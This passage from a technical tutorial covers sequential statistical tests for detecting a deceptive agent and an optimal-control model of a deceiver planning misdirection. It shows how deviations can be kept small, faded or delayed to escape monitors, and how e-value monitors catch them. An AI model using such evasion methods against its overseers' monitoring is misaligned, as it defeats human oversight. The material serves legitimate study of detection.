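They also had to give every action in the attacker's ordinary strategy a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise, a single action with probability zero under $H_0$ would have made the likelihood ratio infinite and ended the test at once. So a deceiver is much safer changing how often it takes ordinary actions than taking an action an ordinary agent never takes.

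Seeing less can only slow detection down. Let $X$ be the full record and $Y$ the part that the observer sees, perhaps with noise that has the same distribution under both hypotheses. The divergence then splits into two parts:

$$D_X=D_Y+D_{X\mid Y},$$

where $D_{X\mid Y}$ is the average divergence that remains in $X$ once $Y$ is known. That term can't be negative, so $D_Y\le D_X$. This is the data-processing inequality, and it means that no analysis of $Y$, however clever, can recover the missing evidence.

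For example, suppose the observer of the truck records only whether each reading is above or below 0.25. The probability of an "above" reading is then 0.60 under one hypothesis and 0.40 under the other, and the divergence falls from 0.125 to 0.079. The average test under $H_1$ lengthens from 21 readings to about 34.

### How small a deviation can stay hidden

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits what any test can achieve, however the observer designs it. If $D_n$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of the whole record under the two hypotheses, then

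$$\alpha+\beta\ \ge\ \tfrac12 e^{-D_n}.$$

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this form to study how much data it takes to detect a human preference. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor of ½ to about 0.69. An observer who ignores the data and always accepts $H_0$ has $\alpha+\beta=1$, so a test whose error probabilities add up to nearly 1 is little better than ignoring the data.

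For independent readings, the divergences add up. A steady shift of $u$ over $n$ readings gives $D_n=nu^2/2$. If the deceiver chooses $u=c/\sqrt n$, then $D_n=c^2/2$ whatever the value of $n$, and

$$\alpha+\beta\ \ge\ 0.69\,e^{-c^2/2}.$$

With $c=1$ the right-hand side is 0.42. This bound is conservative, because an exact calculation for normal readings gives a smallest achievable sum of 0.62.

For the truck, $c=1$ means gaining 0.1 units per minute over a 100-minute journey, or 10 units in all. Over 10,000 minutes, it means gaining 0.01 units per minute, or 100 units in all. The total gain is ten times as large, but the deviation is no easier to detect because the ordinary scatter in the total distance has also grown tenfold.

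This requires the deceiver to know how long the observer will watch. An observer who keeps watching will eventually detect any constant shift. A deceiver who doesn't know the length can let the shift fade, for instance to $1/i$ at the $i$-th reading. The total divergence then never exceeds $\pi^2/12$, or about 0.82, so the two error probabilities always add up to at least 0.30. But the truck then gains only about 5 units in the first 100 minutes and about 10 in the first 10,000.

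The inequality also shows how close Wald's test comes to the limit. For a sequential test, $D_n$ becomes the average number of readings under $H_1$ times the divergence per reading. In the running example, any test with 5% error rates therefore needs an average of at least about 15 readings under $H_1$, and Wald's test needs 21.

### When the truth is neither hypothesis

All this assumes that a deviating truck behaves as $H_1$ predicts. Suppose instead that the readings come from a third distribution, $g$. The average step of the sum is then

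$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\right]=D(g\|f_0)-D(g\|f_1).$$

The sum rises if $g$ is closer to $f_1$ and falls if $g$ is closer to $f_0$, so the test favours the nearer model. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas proved that if the average step has the wrong sign, the probability of a wrong decision approaches 1 as the thresholds rise, even though the test then collects more data.

In the running example, readings with a true mean of $m$ move the sum by $0.5m-0.125$ on average. Hory and Hero, in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test for the detection of a single electron spin*, set out Wald's approximations for this situation. They require a non-zero number $h$ for which the average of $(f_1/f_0)^h$ is 1, and here $h=1-4m$. With thresholds $\pm b$, the probability of accepting $H_0$ is

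$$L=\frac{1}{1+e^{-hb}},$$

and the average number of readings is $b(1-2L)/(0.5m-0.125)$. Ignoring overshoot, this gives the following results.

| True mean | Average step | Chance of accepting $H_0$ | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.375 | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 0 ($H_0$) | −0.125 | 95% | 21 |
| 0.1 | −0.075 | 85% | 28 |
| 0.2 | −0.025 | 64% | 34 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 35 |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 36% | 34 |
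| 0.5 ($H_1$) | 0.125 | 5% | 21 |

A truck that gains 0.2 units per minute passes as ordinary 64% of the time, after about 34 readings. By then it is about 7 units ahead of its usual run. Demanding error rates of 0.1% would make things worse, because the truck would then pass 80% of the time, after an average of 165 readings.

With a mean of 0.25, the sum has no drift and reaches a threshold only through random fluctuation, so the two verdicts are equally likely. A truck that falls behind by 0.5 units per minute deviates from its run as much as $H_1$ predicts, but in the opposite direction. The test almost always accepts it as ordinary, and does so faster than it would accept a truck that was ordinary.

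A decoy driver who wants the observer to accept $H_1$ can use this too. If the truck gains only 0.3 units per minute instead of the full 0.5, the observer still accepts $H_1$ 64% of the time.

Near the midpoint, the sequential test can also take longer than a fixed-size test. With 5% error rates, it still needs fewer readings on average, 35 against 43. With 0.1% error rates, it would need about 191 readings at the midpoint, against 153 for a fixed-size test. In an example from *Fading Boundaries* (Fauß and Poor, 2020), the test must decide whether a coin lands heads 80% or 20% of the time, with error rates of about one in ten thousand. If the coin is actually fair, the sequential test takes about four more flips on average than the fixed-size test, and more than 65 flips in about 5% of runs.

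Fauß and Poor also point out that the sequential test gives no reliable sign that both models are wrong. A fixed-size test may give a warning by barely passing, but a sequential one always ends near one of its thresholds. The only clue is an unusually long run.

The usual remedy, which Wald proposed, is to stop after a maximum number of readings, whatever the sum. The observer can also design the test so that the average number of readings, at whichever true mean makes it largest, is as small as possible. This is called the Kiefer–Weiss problem, after Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss. Both approaches limit the delay, but a truck with a mean of 0.25 still fits neither hypothesis.

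### Testing against many alternatives

To catch deviations that a single $H_1$ would miss, the observer can average the likelihood ratios for several alternatives, as the previous section described. If the true alternative has weight $w$ in the average, the averaged ratio is at least $w$ times the ratio for that alternative. So it reaches a threshold $A$ no later than the single ratio reaches $A/w$. Gauthier and colleagues obtain the bound

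$$\mathbb{E}[n]\le\frac{\log A+\log(1/w)+C}{D},$$

where $D$ is the divergence of the true alternative from $H_0$ and $C$ allows for overshoot. The observer pays $\log(1/w)$ in extra evidence for not knowing which alternative is true.

If a truck gains 0.2 units per minute, then $D=0.02$, and an observer who tested for exactly this rate and raised an alarm at a ratio of 20 would need about 150 readings. If 0.2 is one of five equally weighted alternatives, the bound rises to about 230 readings, leaving out overshoot. That is slow, but the original test would probably have declared the truck ordinary after 34 readings. The evidence required also grows slowly with the number of alternatives, and a thousand of them would add only 6.9.

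The test can catch a deviation even if the true mean isn't on the list of alternatives. In the normal example, the ratio for an alternative mean $a>0$ tends to grow whenever the true mean is above $a/2$. An alternative of 0.2 therefore helps to catch any mean above 0.1, but a truck whose mean stays below half the smallest positive alternative still looks ordinary.

Gauthier and colleagues tested a mixture in a simulated hunt on a 10×10 grid. Under $H_0$ a predator moved at random, while the suspect mixed random moves with chasing the prey. The monitor was not given $\varepsilon$, how often the suspect chased, so it averaged over five possible values from 0.1 to 0.9. Detection times scaled as $1/\varepsilon^2$, even though some of the true values, such as 0.2 and 0.05, were not among those five.

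Badly chosen weights delay detection. In the simulations of *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025), the test lost power when the assumed spread of effects was wrong, though the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit. To choose the weights, *Nearly Minimax One-Sided Mixture-Based Sequential Tests* (2011) multiplies each alternative's average detection time by its divergence and makes the largest product as small as possible, so a faint deviation can take longer to detect. The paper argues against minimizing the longest detection time without this scaling, because the faintest alternative would dominate the design and the test would be needlessly slow for the others.

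The observer can also use the generalised likelihood ratio, which replaces $f_1$ with whichever alternative fits the data best. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas discuss Wassily Hoeffding's version, in which the observer rejects $H_0$ if the observed frequencies diverge from the distribution under $H_0$ by more than a set amount. This test requires no list of alternatives. With a suitable threshold and large samples, its error probabilities shrink as fast as those of a test designed with $f_1$ known.

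But the best-fitting alternative also fits the noise. For normal readings with an unknown mean, the generalised log-likelihood ratio after $n$ readings is $n\bar x^2/2$, where $\bar x$ is their average. If $H_0$ is true, the chance that this exceeds $\log 20$ at any one time is about 1.4%. An observer who checks after every reading risks a false alarm each time, and is certain to raise one eventually. The threshold must therefore rise with the number of readings, or the observer must fix that number in advance.

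### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An e-value is a measure of evidence that avoids this problem. It is a non-negative quantity $E$ whose average under $H_0$ is at most 1. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against $H_0$ in a game that is fair if $H_0$ is true. Nobody can expect to make money in a fair game, so large winnings are evidence against $H_0$.

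The likelihood ratio of a single reading is an e-value, because

$$\mathbb{E}_0\left[\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\right]=\int f_0(x)\,\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx=1.$$

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes that the average of two e-values is an e-value, and so is the product of two independent ones. Averaging is like splitting money among several bets, and multiplying is like staking the proceeds of one bet on the next. Multiplying also works for dependent readings if each new bet is fair given everything seen so far. When part of the state is hidden, the observer's ratio of predictions meets this condition if its model of $H_0$ is right.

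Let $M_n$ be the bettor's wealth after $n$ readings, starting from $M_0=1$. Ville's inequality states that if $H_0$ is true, the chance that $M_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The proof is short. Suppose that the bettor stops when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, or after $N$ readings if that comes first. Since the game is fair or unfavourable, average wealth on stopping is at most 1. Every run that reached the target ended with at least $1/\alpha$, so

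$$1\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha\,\Pr(\text{the target is reached by reading }N).$$

The probability is therefore at most $\alpha$. This holds for every $N$, and so it holds for an observer who never stops watching.

The guarantee therefore holds even if an observer checks after every reading, stops for any reason, or continues past its planned stopping point. In one run of the hunting simulation, the monitor's wealth reached 30 after eight moves, above the threshold of 20, and fell back to 8 on the next move. The alarm still counts, because the guarantee covers the highest value that wealth ever reaches.

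If the bets are likelihood ratios, this is Wald's test without its lower threshold. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) calls it the power-one SPRT, which rejects $H_0$ when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ and never accepts it. With $\alpha=5\%$, the observer of an ordinary truck will never stop watching in at least 95% of cases. This is fine for a monitor that runs continuously, but not for an observer who must decide whether to let the truck through a gate.

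The guarantee fails if the observer's $H_0$ is out of date. Suppose traffic has become lighter since the observer last measured the usual run, and innocent trucks now gain 0.3 units per minute. A bettor who uses the ratio for a mean of 0.5 will then gain money on average and eventually raise an alarm over every innocent truck.

### Monitoring play for departures from equilibrium

Gauthier and colleagues use e-values to monitor whether players who repeat the same game many times are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can increase its average payoff by changing only its own strategy. Under $H_0$, the players are in some equilibrium, which the monitor doesn't have to know. Under $H_1$, at least one player could gain $\eta$ or more per round by switching to a particular action. The margin $\eta$ is necessary because the test could take arbitrarily long to detect an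 arbitrarily small gain.

The monitor places a separate bet for every player and every action that the player could switch to. After each round, it works out

$$X=\text{payoff received}-\text{payoff from the other action},$$

holding the other players' actions fixed. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so $X$ lies between −1 and 1. The monitor then multiplies the wealth for that bet by $1-sX$, where the stake $s$ is between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, $X$ averages at least zero, so the factor averages at most 1 and is an e-value. If the player would have done better with the other action, the wealth tends to grow, provided that the stake isn't too large.

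The stake that guarantees the fastest growth in the worst case is $s=\eta$. Since the monitor usually doesn't know $\eta$, it can average over all stakes from 0 to 1. With $m$ bets in total, it raises an alarm when any of them reaches $A=m/\alpha$. By Ville's inequality, each bet causes a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha/m$, so the total is at most $\alpha$. If the players are out of equilibrium, the average time to an alarm is at most

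$$\frac{12\,\log(6A/\eta)}{\eta^2}$$

rounds.

In a simulated game with two players and two actions each, only three of 300 equilibrium runs produced an alarm over 4,000 rounds, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%. Those runs used a cautious stake of 0.05. With a stake of 0.4, the false-alarm rate rose to about 15%, still within the limit.

With $\eta=0.05$ and a stake of 0.1, detection took about 775 rounds on average at a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, and about 911 at 5%. This 18% increase is close to the 19% increase in the logarithm of the threshold, as the formula at the start of this section predicts. The general bound for a monitor that doesn't know $\eta$ is much higher, about 41,000 rounds, because it must hold even for the least favourable payoffs.

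A larger experiment had 20 players of rock-paper-scissors, each playing against all the others. Fifteen chose evenly among the three actions and five chose Rock 60% of the time. The monitor had 60 bets and needed 2,025 rounds on average. Gauthier and colleagues then relaxed the guarantee to limit the expected share of alarms that were false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This cut the average to 1,248 rounds. Using the first 50 rounds only to select the ten most promising bets cut it further, to 802.

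Most of the alarms concerned the fifteen players who were choosing evenly. These alarms were correct in the sense that the monitor detects whether a player has an unused opportunity to do better, even if somebody else's behaviour created it. Because Rock was being played too often, any player could do better by switching to Paper. By my calculation, an even player would gain slightly more from this (about 0.053 per round) than a biased one (about 0.042).

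So departure from equilibrium is not the same as deception. A player who makes honest mistakes, like the timid attacker in the soccer game, departs from equilibrium without trying to mislead anyone. A deceiver who already misleads the observer as profitably as possible has no better action to switch to, so the monitor has nothing to detect. Bluffing in poker, for example, can be part of an equilibrium.

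The observer of the truck would also need to know what the driver would have gained by driving differently, including any benefit from misleading the observer. An observer who knew all this could probably tell what the driver intended without a test. For games in which the state changes, Gauthier and colleagues found that checking for equilibrium was computationally intractable. In those games, as in the soccer and hunting simulations, the monitor tests whether a player is following a specified strategy. That test is closer to what an observer of a deceiver needs, but it requires a model of ordinary behaviour.

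### Deviations that change over time

Gauthier and colleagues' detection times apply to a player who deviates from the start and always in the same way. But a deceiver can behave well at first. If the truck starts with 100 ordinary readings, the log-likelihood ratio falls to about −12.5. If the driver then begins to gain 0.5 units per minute, the log-likelihood ratio takes about 124 more readings to reach $\log 20$, instead of 24. Wald's two-sided test would probably have accepted $H_0$ long before the deviation began.

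The observer can add the hypothesis "the deviation starts at reading $k$" to its mixture for every $k$, with weight $1/(k(k+1))$, since these weights add up to 1. If the deviation starts after 1,000 ordinary readings, the mixture would take about 135 further readings to raise an alarm, while the single ratio would take more than 1,000, with the same guarantee against false alarms. The mixture covers a deviation that starts late and then continues, but not a driver who keeps switching between ordinary and deviant behaviour.

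Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Test-then-Punish*, when they studied tests as a deterrent. Their players agree to choose actions at random with certain probabilities, but each sees only the actions the others take. Each player tests whether the others are keeping to the agreement and switches permanently to punishment once there is enough evidence that they are not. Capitaine and colleagues compare this to anti-doping authorities, who track an athlete's blood markers over time and impose sanctions when the accumulated results become too unlikely for a clean athlete.

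One version of the test uses e-values and limits the probability of ever punishing an innocent player, but it has been proved to deter only players who deviate in the same way throughout. The other version divides the game into batches and tests each one separately, so earlier good behaviour can't offset later deviations. It deters deviations of any kind, but it doesn't limit the overall probability of false punishment. If each batch had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an innocent player would have a 64% chance of at least one within 20 batches.

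## Planning misdirection toward a chosen pattern: the linear-quadratic model

The previous section covered when a test would detect a given deviation. A deceiver can choose the deviation, and Zhou and colleagues work out the best choice for a deceiver that must also complete a journey. They call the deceiver the blue team and the observer the red team. In this part of their model, the observer is the envisioned one.

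### The journey without misdirection

The deceiver steers with the two controls introduced earlier, the acceleration $\alpha_t$ and the direct push $\beta_t$. The push enters the equation for the position,

$$dY_t=(V_t+\beta_t)\,dt+\sigma_W\,dW_t,$$

but leaves no trace in the velocity $V_t$. This is an idealisation, since a real driver has to accelerate in order to gain ground.

The primary task runs from time 0 to time $T$, and the deceiver wants to keep its expected cost as low as possible:

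$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T\Big(\frac{r_\alpha}{2}\alpha_t^2+\frac{r_\beta}{2}\beta_t^2+\frac{r_v}{2}\big(V_t-\bar v(t)\big)^2\Big)dt+\frac{t_v}{2}\big(V_T-\bar v_T\big)^2\right].$$

The first two terms penalise the use of the controls. The third penalises any gap between the velocity and a target $\bar v(t)$, and the last penalises missing the target velocity $\bar v_T$ at the end. The weights $r_\alpha$, $r_\beta$, $r_v$ and $t_v$ are all positive. The motion is linear and the penalties are quadratic, so this is a linear-quadratic control problem, for which solution methods are known.

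The position doesn't appear in this cost, so a push would only add $r_\beta\beta_t^2/2$ to it, and $H_0$ therefore sets the push to zero.

### The evidence that the deceiver wants to create

Zhou and colleagues restrict the push to linear rules, $\beta_t=b_\beta V_t+c_\beta Y_t+d_\beta$, whose coefficients may vary over time. Under $H_0$ all three coefficients are zero. Under $H_1$, $b_\beta$ is still zero, because the observer can't see the velocity, while $c_\beta=f_c(t)$ and $d_\beta=f_d(t)$. Write

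$$p_t=f_c(t)\,Y_t+f_d(t)$$

for the push that $H_1$ predicts.

The deceiver knows the velocity, so the formula given earlier for a continuous path applies with a drift of $V_t$ under $H_0$ and $V_t+p_t$ under $H_1$. Since $(V_t+p_t)^2-V_t^2=2V_tp_t+p_t^2$, the log-likelihood ratio for the whole journey is

$$\log L_T=\frac{1}{\sigma_W^2}\left[\int_0^Tp_t\,dY_t-\int_0^TV_tp_t\,dt-\frac12\int_0^Tp_t^2\,dt\right].$$

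The factor $1/\sigma_W^2$ multiplies all three integrals. In the paper's Proposition 1, a misplaced bracket applies it only to the first. This is wrong because each integral has the same units as $\sigma_W^2$ and the total must be a pure number. At the noise level used in the experiment below, the error would make the other two terms too small by a factor of 16. Proposition 2, which the rest of the model uses, has the factor in the right place.

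The deceiver can't control the noise, so it works with the average of this statistic. Replacing $dY_t$ with $(V_t+\beta_t)\,dt+\sigma_W\,dW_t$ makes the two terms with velocity cancel, and the noise term averages to zero. This leaves

$$\sigma_W^2\,\mathbb{E}[\log L_T]=\int_0^T\mathbb{E}\Big[p_t\beta_t-\tfrac12p_t^2\Big]dt.$$

The expression in the large brackets equals $\tfrac12\beta_t^2-\tfrac12(\beta_t-p_t)^2$, so the evidence for $H_1$ grows, on average, when the actual push is closer to the predicted push than to zero. The truck test followed the same rule, with a mean of 0.25 as the midpoint between the hypotheses.

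### Solving the deceiver's problem

The deceiver now minimises

$$J-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log L_T,$$

where $\lambda$ is the misdirection intensity (unrelated to the likelihood ratio $\lambda_n$ of the first section). Dividing it by its largest permitted value gives the relative intensity,

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda}{r_\beta\sigma_W^2},\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1.$$

Collecting every term of the running cost that contains $\beta_t$ or $p_t$ and completing the square gives

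$$\frac{r_\beta}{2}\Big[(\beta_t-\kappa p_t)^2+\kappa(1-\kappa)\,p_t^2\Big].$$

The first part is zero if the deceiver carries out exactly a fraction $\kappa$ of the pattern. The second part doesn't depend on the current push, so the deceiver can reduce it only by making $p_t$ smaller.

If the pattern is a constant push $u$, with $f_c=0$ and $f_d=u$, the deceiver has no way to change $p_t$. The best push is then exactly $\kappa u$, and the deceiver accelerates just as it would on an honest journey. For the truck that was supposed to gain 0.5 units per minute under $H_1$, a relative intensity of 0.4 means gaining 0.2. With thresholds set for 5% error rates, and ignoring overshoot, the test accepts $H_1$ with probability

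$$\frac{1}{1+19^{\,1-2\kappa}},$$

provided that the journey is long enough for it to finish. This is 5% with no misdirection, about 10% at $\kappa=0.12$, 50% at $\kappa=\tfrac12$ and 95% at $\kappa=1$.

If the pattern depends on the position, today's driving affects tomorrow's predicted push, and the deceiver has to plan ahead. Zhou and colleagues use dynamic programming. Let $\mathcal{V}(t,v,y)$ be the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onwards, starting from velocity $v$ and position $y$. On an optimal path, the cost paid over the next instant must exactly offset the expected change in $\mathcal{V}$. This requirement is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

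$$\partial_t\mathcal{V}+\min_{\alpha,\beta}\Big\{\alpha\,\partial_v\mathcal{V}+(v+\beta)\,\partial_y\mathcal{V}+\tfrac12\sigma_B^2\,\partial_{vv}\mathcal{V}+\tfrac12\sigma_W^2\,\partial_{yy}\mathcal{V}+h\Big\}=0,$$

where $h$ is the running cost including misdirection. Setting the derivatives with respect to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\hat\alpha=-\frac{1}{r_\alpha}\partial_v\mathcal{V},\qquad\hat\beta=\kappa p_t-\frac{1}{r_\beta}\partial_y\mathcal{V}.$$

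The deceiver follows a fraction of the pattern and then corrects for the effect of its position on future costs.

Since all the costs are quadratic, a natural guess is that $\mathcal{V}$ is quadratic too:

$$\mathcal{V}=\frac{\mu_t}{2}v^2+\eta_tvy+\frac{\rho_t}{2}y^2+\gamma_tv+\theta_ty+\xi_t.$$

(Here $\gamma_t$ is just a coefficient and not the variance of an estimate, as it was earlier.) Substituting the guess turns the equation into a polynomial in $v$ and $y$, and each coefficient of the polynomial must be zero. In terms of $\kappa$, the resulting ordinary differential equations are

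$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\mu&=\tfrac{1}{r_\alpha}\mu^2+\tfrac{1}{r_\beta}\eta^2-2\eta-r_v,\\
\dot\eta&=\tfrac{1}{r_\alpha}\mu\eta+\tfrac{1}{r_\beta}\rho\eta-\rho-\kappa f_c\eta,\\
\dot\rho&=\tfrac{1}{r_\alpha}\eta^2+\tfrac{1}{r_\beta}\rho^2-2\kappa f_c\rho-r_\beta\kappa(1-\kappa)f_c^2,\\
\dot\gamma&=\tfrac{1}{r_\alpha}\mu\gamma+\tfrac{1}{r_\beta}\eta\theta-\theta+r_v\bar v-\kappa f_d\eta,\\
\dot\theta&=\tfrac{1}{r_\alpha}\eta\gamma+\tfrac{1}{r_\beta}\rho\theta-\kappa f_c\theta-\kappa f_d\rho-r_\beta\kappa(1-\kappa)f_cf_d,
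\end{aligned}$$

and a sixth equation gives $\xi_t$, which affects the total cost but not the driving. At time $T$, $\mu=t_v$, $\gamma=-t_v\bar v_T$, and $\eta$, $\rho$ and $\theta$ are zero. A computer solves the equations backwards from there. The first three form a closed system, after which the equations for $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are linear. The optimal controls are

$$\hat\alpha=-\frac{\mu_tv+\eta_ty+\gamma_t}{r_\alpha},\qquad
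\hat\beta=\kappa\,(f_cy+f_d)-\frac{\eta_tv+\rho_ty+\theta_t}{r_\beta}.$$

Zhou and colleagues call this solution semi-explicit because the formulas for the controls are exact, but their coefficients come from a numerical calculation that the deceiver does once, before setting out. The noise levels enter these five equations only through $\kappa$, so with a fixed $\lambda$, a noisier position leads to less misdirection because each unit of push provides less evidence.

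At full intensity, $\kappa=1$, the term with $\kappa(1-\kappa)$ disappears and $\eta$, $\rho$ and $\theta$ are zero throughout. The push is then exactly $f_cy+f_d$, and the acceleration is the same as on an honest journey. At intermediate intensities, the push generally also depends on the velocity, through $\eta_t$, so the vehicle moves in a way that neither hypothesis describes.

### Why the intensity has an upper limit

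If $\kappa$ were above 1, the term $\kappa(1-\kappa)p_t^2$ would be negative, so the deceiver would earn a reward for making the predicted push as large as possible. It could do this by driving far from wherever the pattern predicts no push. For a long enough journey, the reward could outweigh any cost of getting there, and the problem would have no best solution.

Zhou and colleagues prove in their earlier conference paper that this can't happen for $0\le\kappa\le1$. A standard theorem guarantees a unique solution close to time $T$, so the only danger is that a coefficient becomes infinite further back. To rule this out, they write the first three equations as a matrix Riccati equation, the usual form in linear-quadratic control. Its unknown is the matrix with entries $\mu$, $\eta$, $\eta$ and $\rho$, and its cost matrix is

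$$Q(t)=\begin{pmatrix}r_v&0\\0&r_\beta\kappa(1-\kappa)f_c(t)^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is known to stay bounded if $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues, and the proof uses the limit on $\kappa$ at this step. The linear equations for $\gamma$ and $\theta$ then have bounded coefficients, so their solutions stay bounded too.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a larger $\lambda$ can also work on a short journey. For example, if the deceiver can't accelerate, the pattern is the constant $f_c=1$, and $\lambda$ is twice the permitted intensity, the equation for $\rho$ has a solution only if the journey lasts less than about 0.62 time units.

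### What the experiment found

In the main experiment on the deceiver's choices, the journey lasts one time unit and starts from position 4 at velocity 2. The target velocity falls steadily from 2 to 1. Both noise levels are 0.25, the weights $r_\alpha$, $r_v$ and $t_v$ are 1, and $r_\beta$ is 10. The pattern is $f_c(t)=\sin(10\pi t)$ with $f_d=0$, so under $H_1$ the push changes direction every tenth of a time unit. With these values, the largest permitted $\lambda$ is 0.625.

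Zhou and colleagues estimated the averages from 10,000 simulated journeys. For comparison, the last column below gives a simple estimate that assumes the deceiver performs a fraction $\kappa$ of the pattern and its position is otherwise unaffected.

| $\lambda$ | $\kappa$ | Primary cost | $\mathbb{E}\log L_T$ | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −96.98 | −96.98 |
| 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.44 | −87.26 | −89.2 |
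| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.78 | −78.14 | −81.5 |
| 0.075 | 0.12 | 1.32 | −69.55 | −73.7 |

Misdirection moves the statistic in the intended direction, but each further unit of evidence adds more to the primary cost. The first step in $\lambda$ adds 9.7 units of evidence and raises the primary cost by 0.11, or about 0.011 per unit. The next two steps raise it by about 0.037 and 0.063 per unit. These rates are close to the midpoints of the corresponding ranges of $\lambda$, as they should be, because an optimal deceiver adds evidence until the last unit raises the primary cost by exactly $\lambda$.

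The statistic improves by more than the simple estimate because the deceiver also brakes. The pattern predicts larger swings the further the vehicle is from zero, and missing those swings is stronger evidence for $H_0$, so the deceiver tries to stay closer to zero. Solving the equations for this journey gives an initial acceleration of about −1.6 at the highest intensity, compared with −0.6 without misdirection. Following 12% of the pattern accounts for about 23 of the 27 units gained, and staying closer to zero accounts for the other four.

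Even at the highest intensity in the table, the statistic is strongly negative. A typical log-likelihood ratio of −70 means that the record is about $10^{30}$ times as probable under $H_0$ as under $H_1$. The ratio is this low partly because the pattern predicts pushes of 4 or more in alternating directions on a vehicle whose own velocity is 2 or less, so $H_1$ describes a vehicle that lurches forwards and backwards five times. The actual pushes at $\kappa=0.12$ are mostly below 0.7.

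The paper's formulas also show how much misdirection it would take to change the sign. With $f_d=0$, substituting the optimal push into the expected statistic gives

$$\sigma_W^2\,\mathbb{E}[\log L_T]=\int_0^T\Big\{\big(\kappa-\tfrac12\big)f_c^2\,\mathbb{E}[Y_t^2]-\frac{f_c}{r_\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y_t\,(\eta_tV_t+\rho_tY_t+\theta_t)\big]\Big\}dt.$$

The coefficients $\eta_t$, $\rho_t$ and $\theta_t$ are of order $f_c^2$, so for a weak pattern the first term dominates and the sign matches that of $\kappa-\tfrac12$. The pattern in the experiment isn't weak, but it changes sign so quickly that the second term nearly cancels out. To leading order, the average evidence therefore favours $H_1$ only above half the permitted intensity. In the experiment, that threshold is a $\lambda$ of about 0.31, more than four times the highest value in the table.

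Zhou and colleagues don't report this calculation or results for higher intensities on this journey, but their equations allow rough estimates. Raising the statistic to zero would have a cost of about 14, over forty times that of the honest journey. Full intensity would have a cost of about 64 and raise the statistic to about +102. A deceiver limited to the intensities in the table makes $H_0$ look a little less certain, but doesn't make $H_1$ look likely.

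The envisioned observer would also typically accept $H_0$ early in the journey. With thresholds for 5% error rates, the average sum passes the lower threshold about a twentieth of the way through, at every intensity in the table. But the deceiver's cost function includes the evidence from the entire journey, so most of the improvement from −97 to −70 comes too late to affect the decision.

Zhou and colleagues also compared patterns at $\lambda=0.075$. A constant $f_c$ of 0.5 pushed the position up, a constant $f_c$ of −0.25 pushed it down, and a periodic pattern made it oscillate. The pattern therefore shapes the path the observer sees, even at an intensity where the test would favour $H_0$.

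### What the observer would be wrong about

At full intensity the vehicle follows the pattern exactly, so an observer who accepts $H_1$ is right about the motion, and it is hard to see where the deception lies. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), for example, defines one agent as deceiving another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the first agent does not believe the proposition itself. The observer's belief that the vehicle is following the pattern is true, so the second condition is not met.

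At intermediate intensities, both hypotheses are false. Above half intensity, the observer tends to accept $H_1$ and overestimate the push, as the deceiver wants. Below half intensity, it tends to accept $H_0$ and wrongly conclude that nobody is disturbing the position, which is the opposite of what the deceiver wants it to believe.

Zhou and colleagues mainly mean beliefs about intentions. In the conference paper, they describe the deceiver as misleading the observer into "forming incorrect beliefs on its intentions", and a real movement can do that. An army that marches towards one river crossing to draw defenders away from another really is marching there, and the defenders are wrong only about the reason. Similarly, a driver might take a truck past the harbour so that a watcher thinks the cargo is going to sea. The primary task in the model gives the deceiver no reason to use $\beta$,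 so an observer who thinks the pattern helps with the journey is mistaken.

This use of the word is reasonable, but the model does not include the false belief. The equations have no variable for the purpose the observer attributes to the pattern, or for what the observer does after reaching a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues also write that rejecting $H_0$ indicates strategic misdirection. At full intensity, an observer who interpreted the rejection that way would be right about both the motion and the reason for it.

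They also describe the deceiver as concealing its objective. Whether concealment is deception depends on the definition. Zhu (2022), in *Cyber Deception*, counts preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as deception, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists this as disputed.

The push can conceal the target velocity from an observer who doesn't allow for it. With a constant $f_c$ of 0.5 at full intensity, the initial push is 2, so the position advances as if the velocity were 4 instead of 2. But an observer who has accepted $H_1$ can subtract the predicted push from each movement, leaving only the velocity and the noise. So the concealment works against an observer who believes $H_0$, even though the deceiver's cost function rewards evidence for $H_1$. *$\aleph$-IPOMDP* (2024), which models deception between agents that reason about each other's beliefs, treats avoiding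 detection as critical to any deceptive move, whereas the deceiver in Zhou and colleagues' model spends effort to make its pattern easier to detect.

One way to resolve this is to let $H_1$ be the motion expected of a vehicle with a different goal. An observer who accepted $H_1$ would then have a false belief about where the vehicle is going, even if the observer had described its movements correctly.

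### Planners that simulate beliefs about goals

Other planners already simulate an observer who assigns a probability to each possible goal, then choose movements that make those probabilities misleading. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning version, in which the agent's reward depends partly on what the observer believes about its goal.

In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu derive the simulated observer's beliefs from the principle of maximum entropy. Their observer expects the agent to prefer cheap routes to its goal but to be otherwise as random as possible. An efficiency parameter sets how strong the preference is. The probability of goal $G$ once the agent has reached state $s$ is approximately

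$$\Pr(G\mid s)\ \propto\ \Pr(G)\,e^{\,W_G(s)-W_G(s_1)},$$

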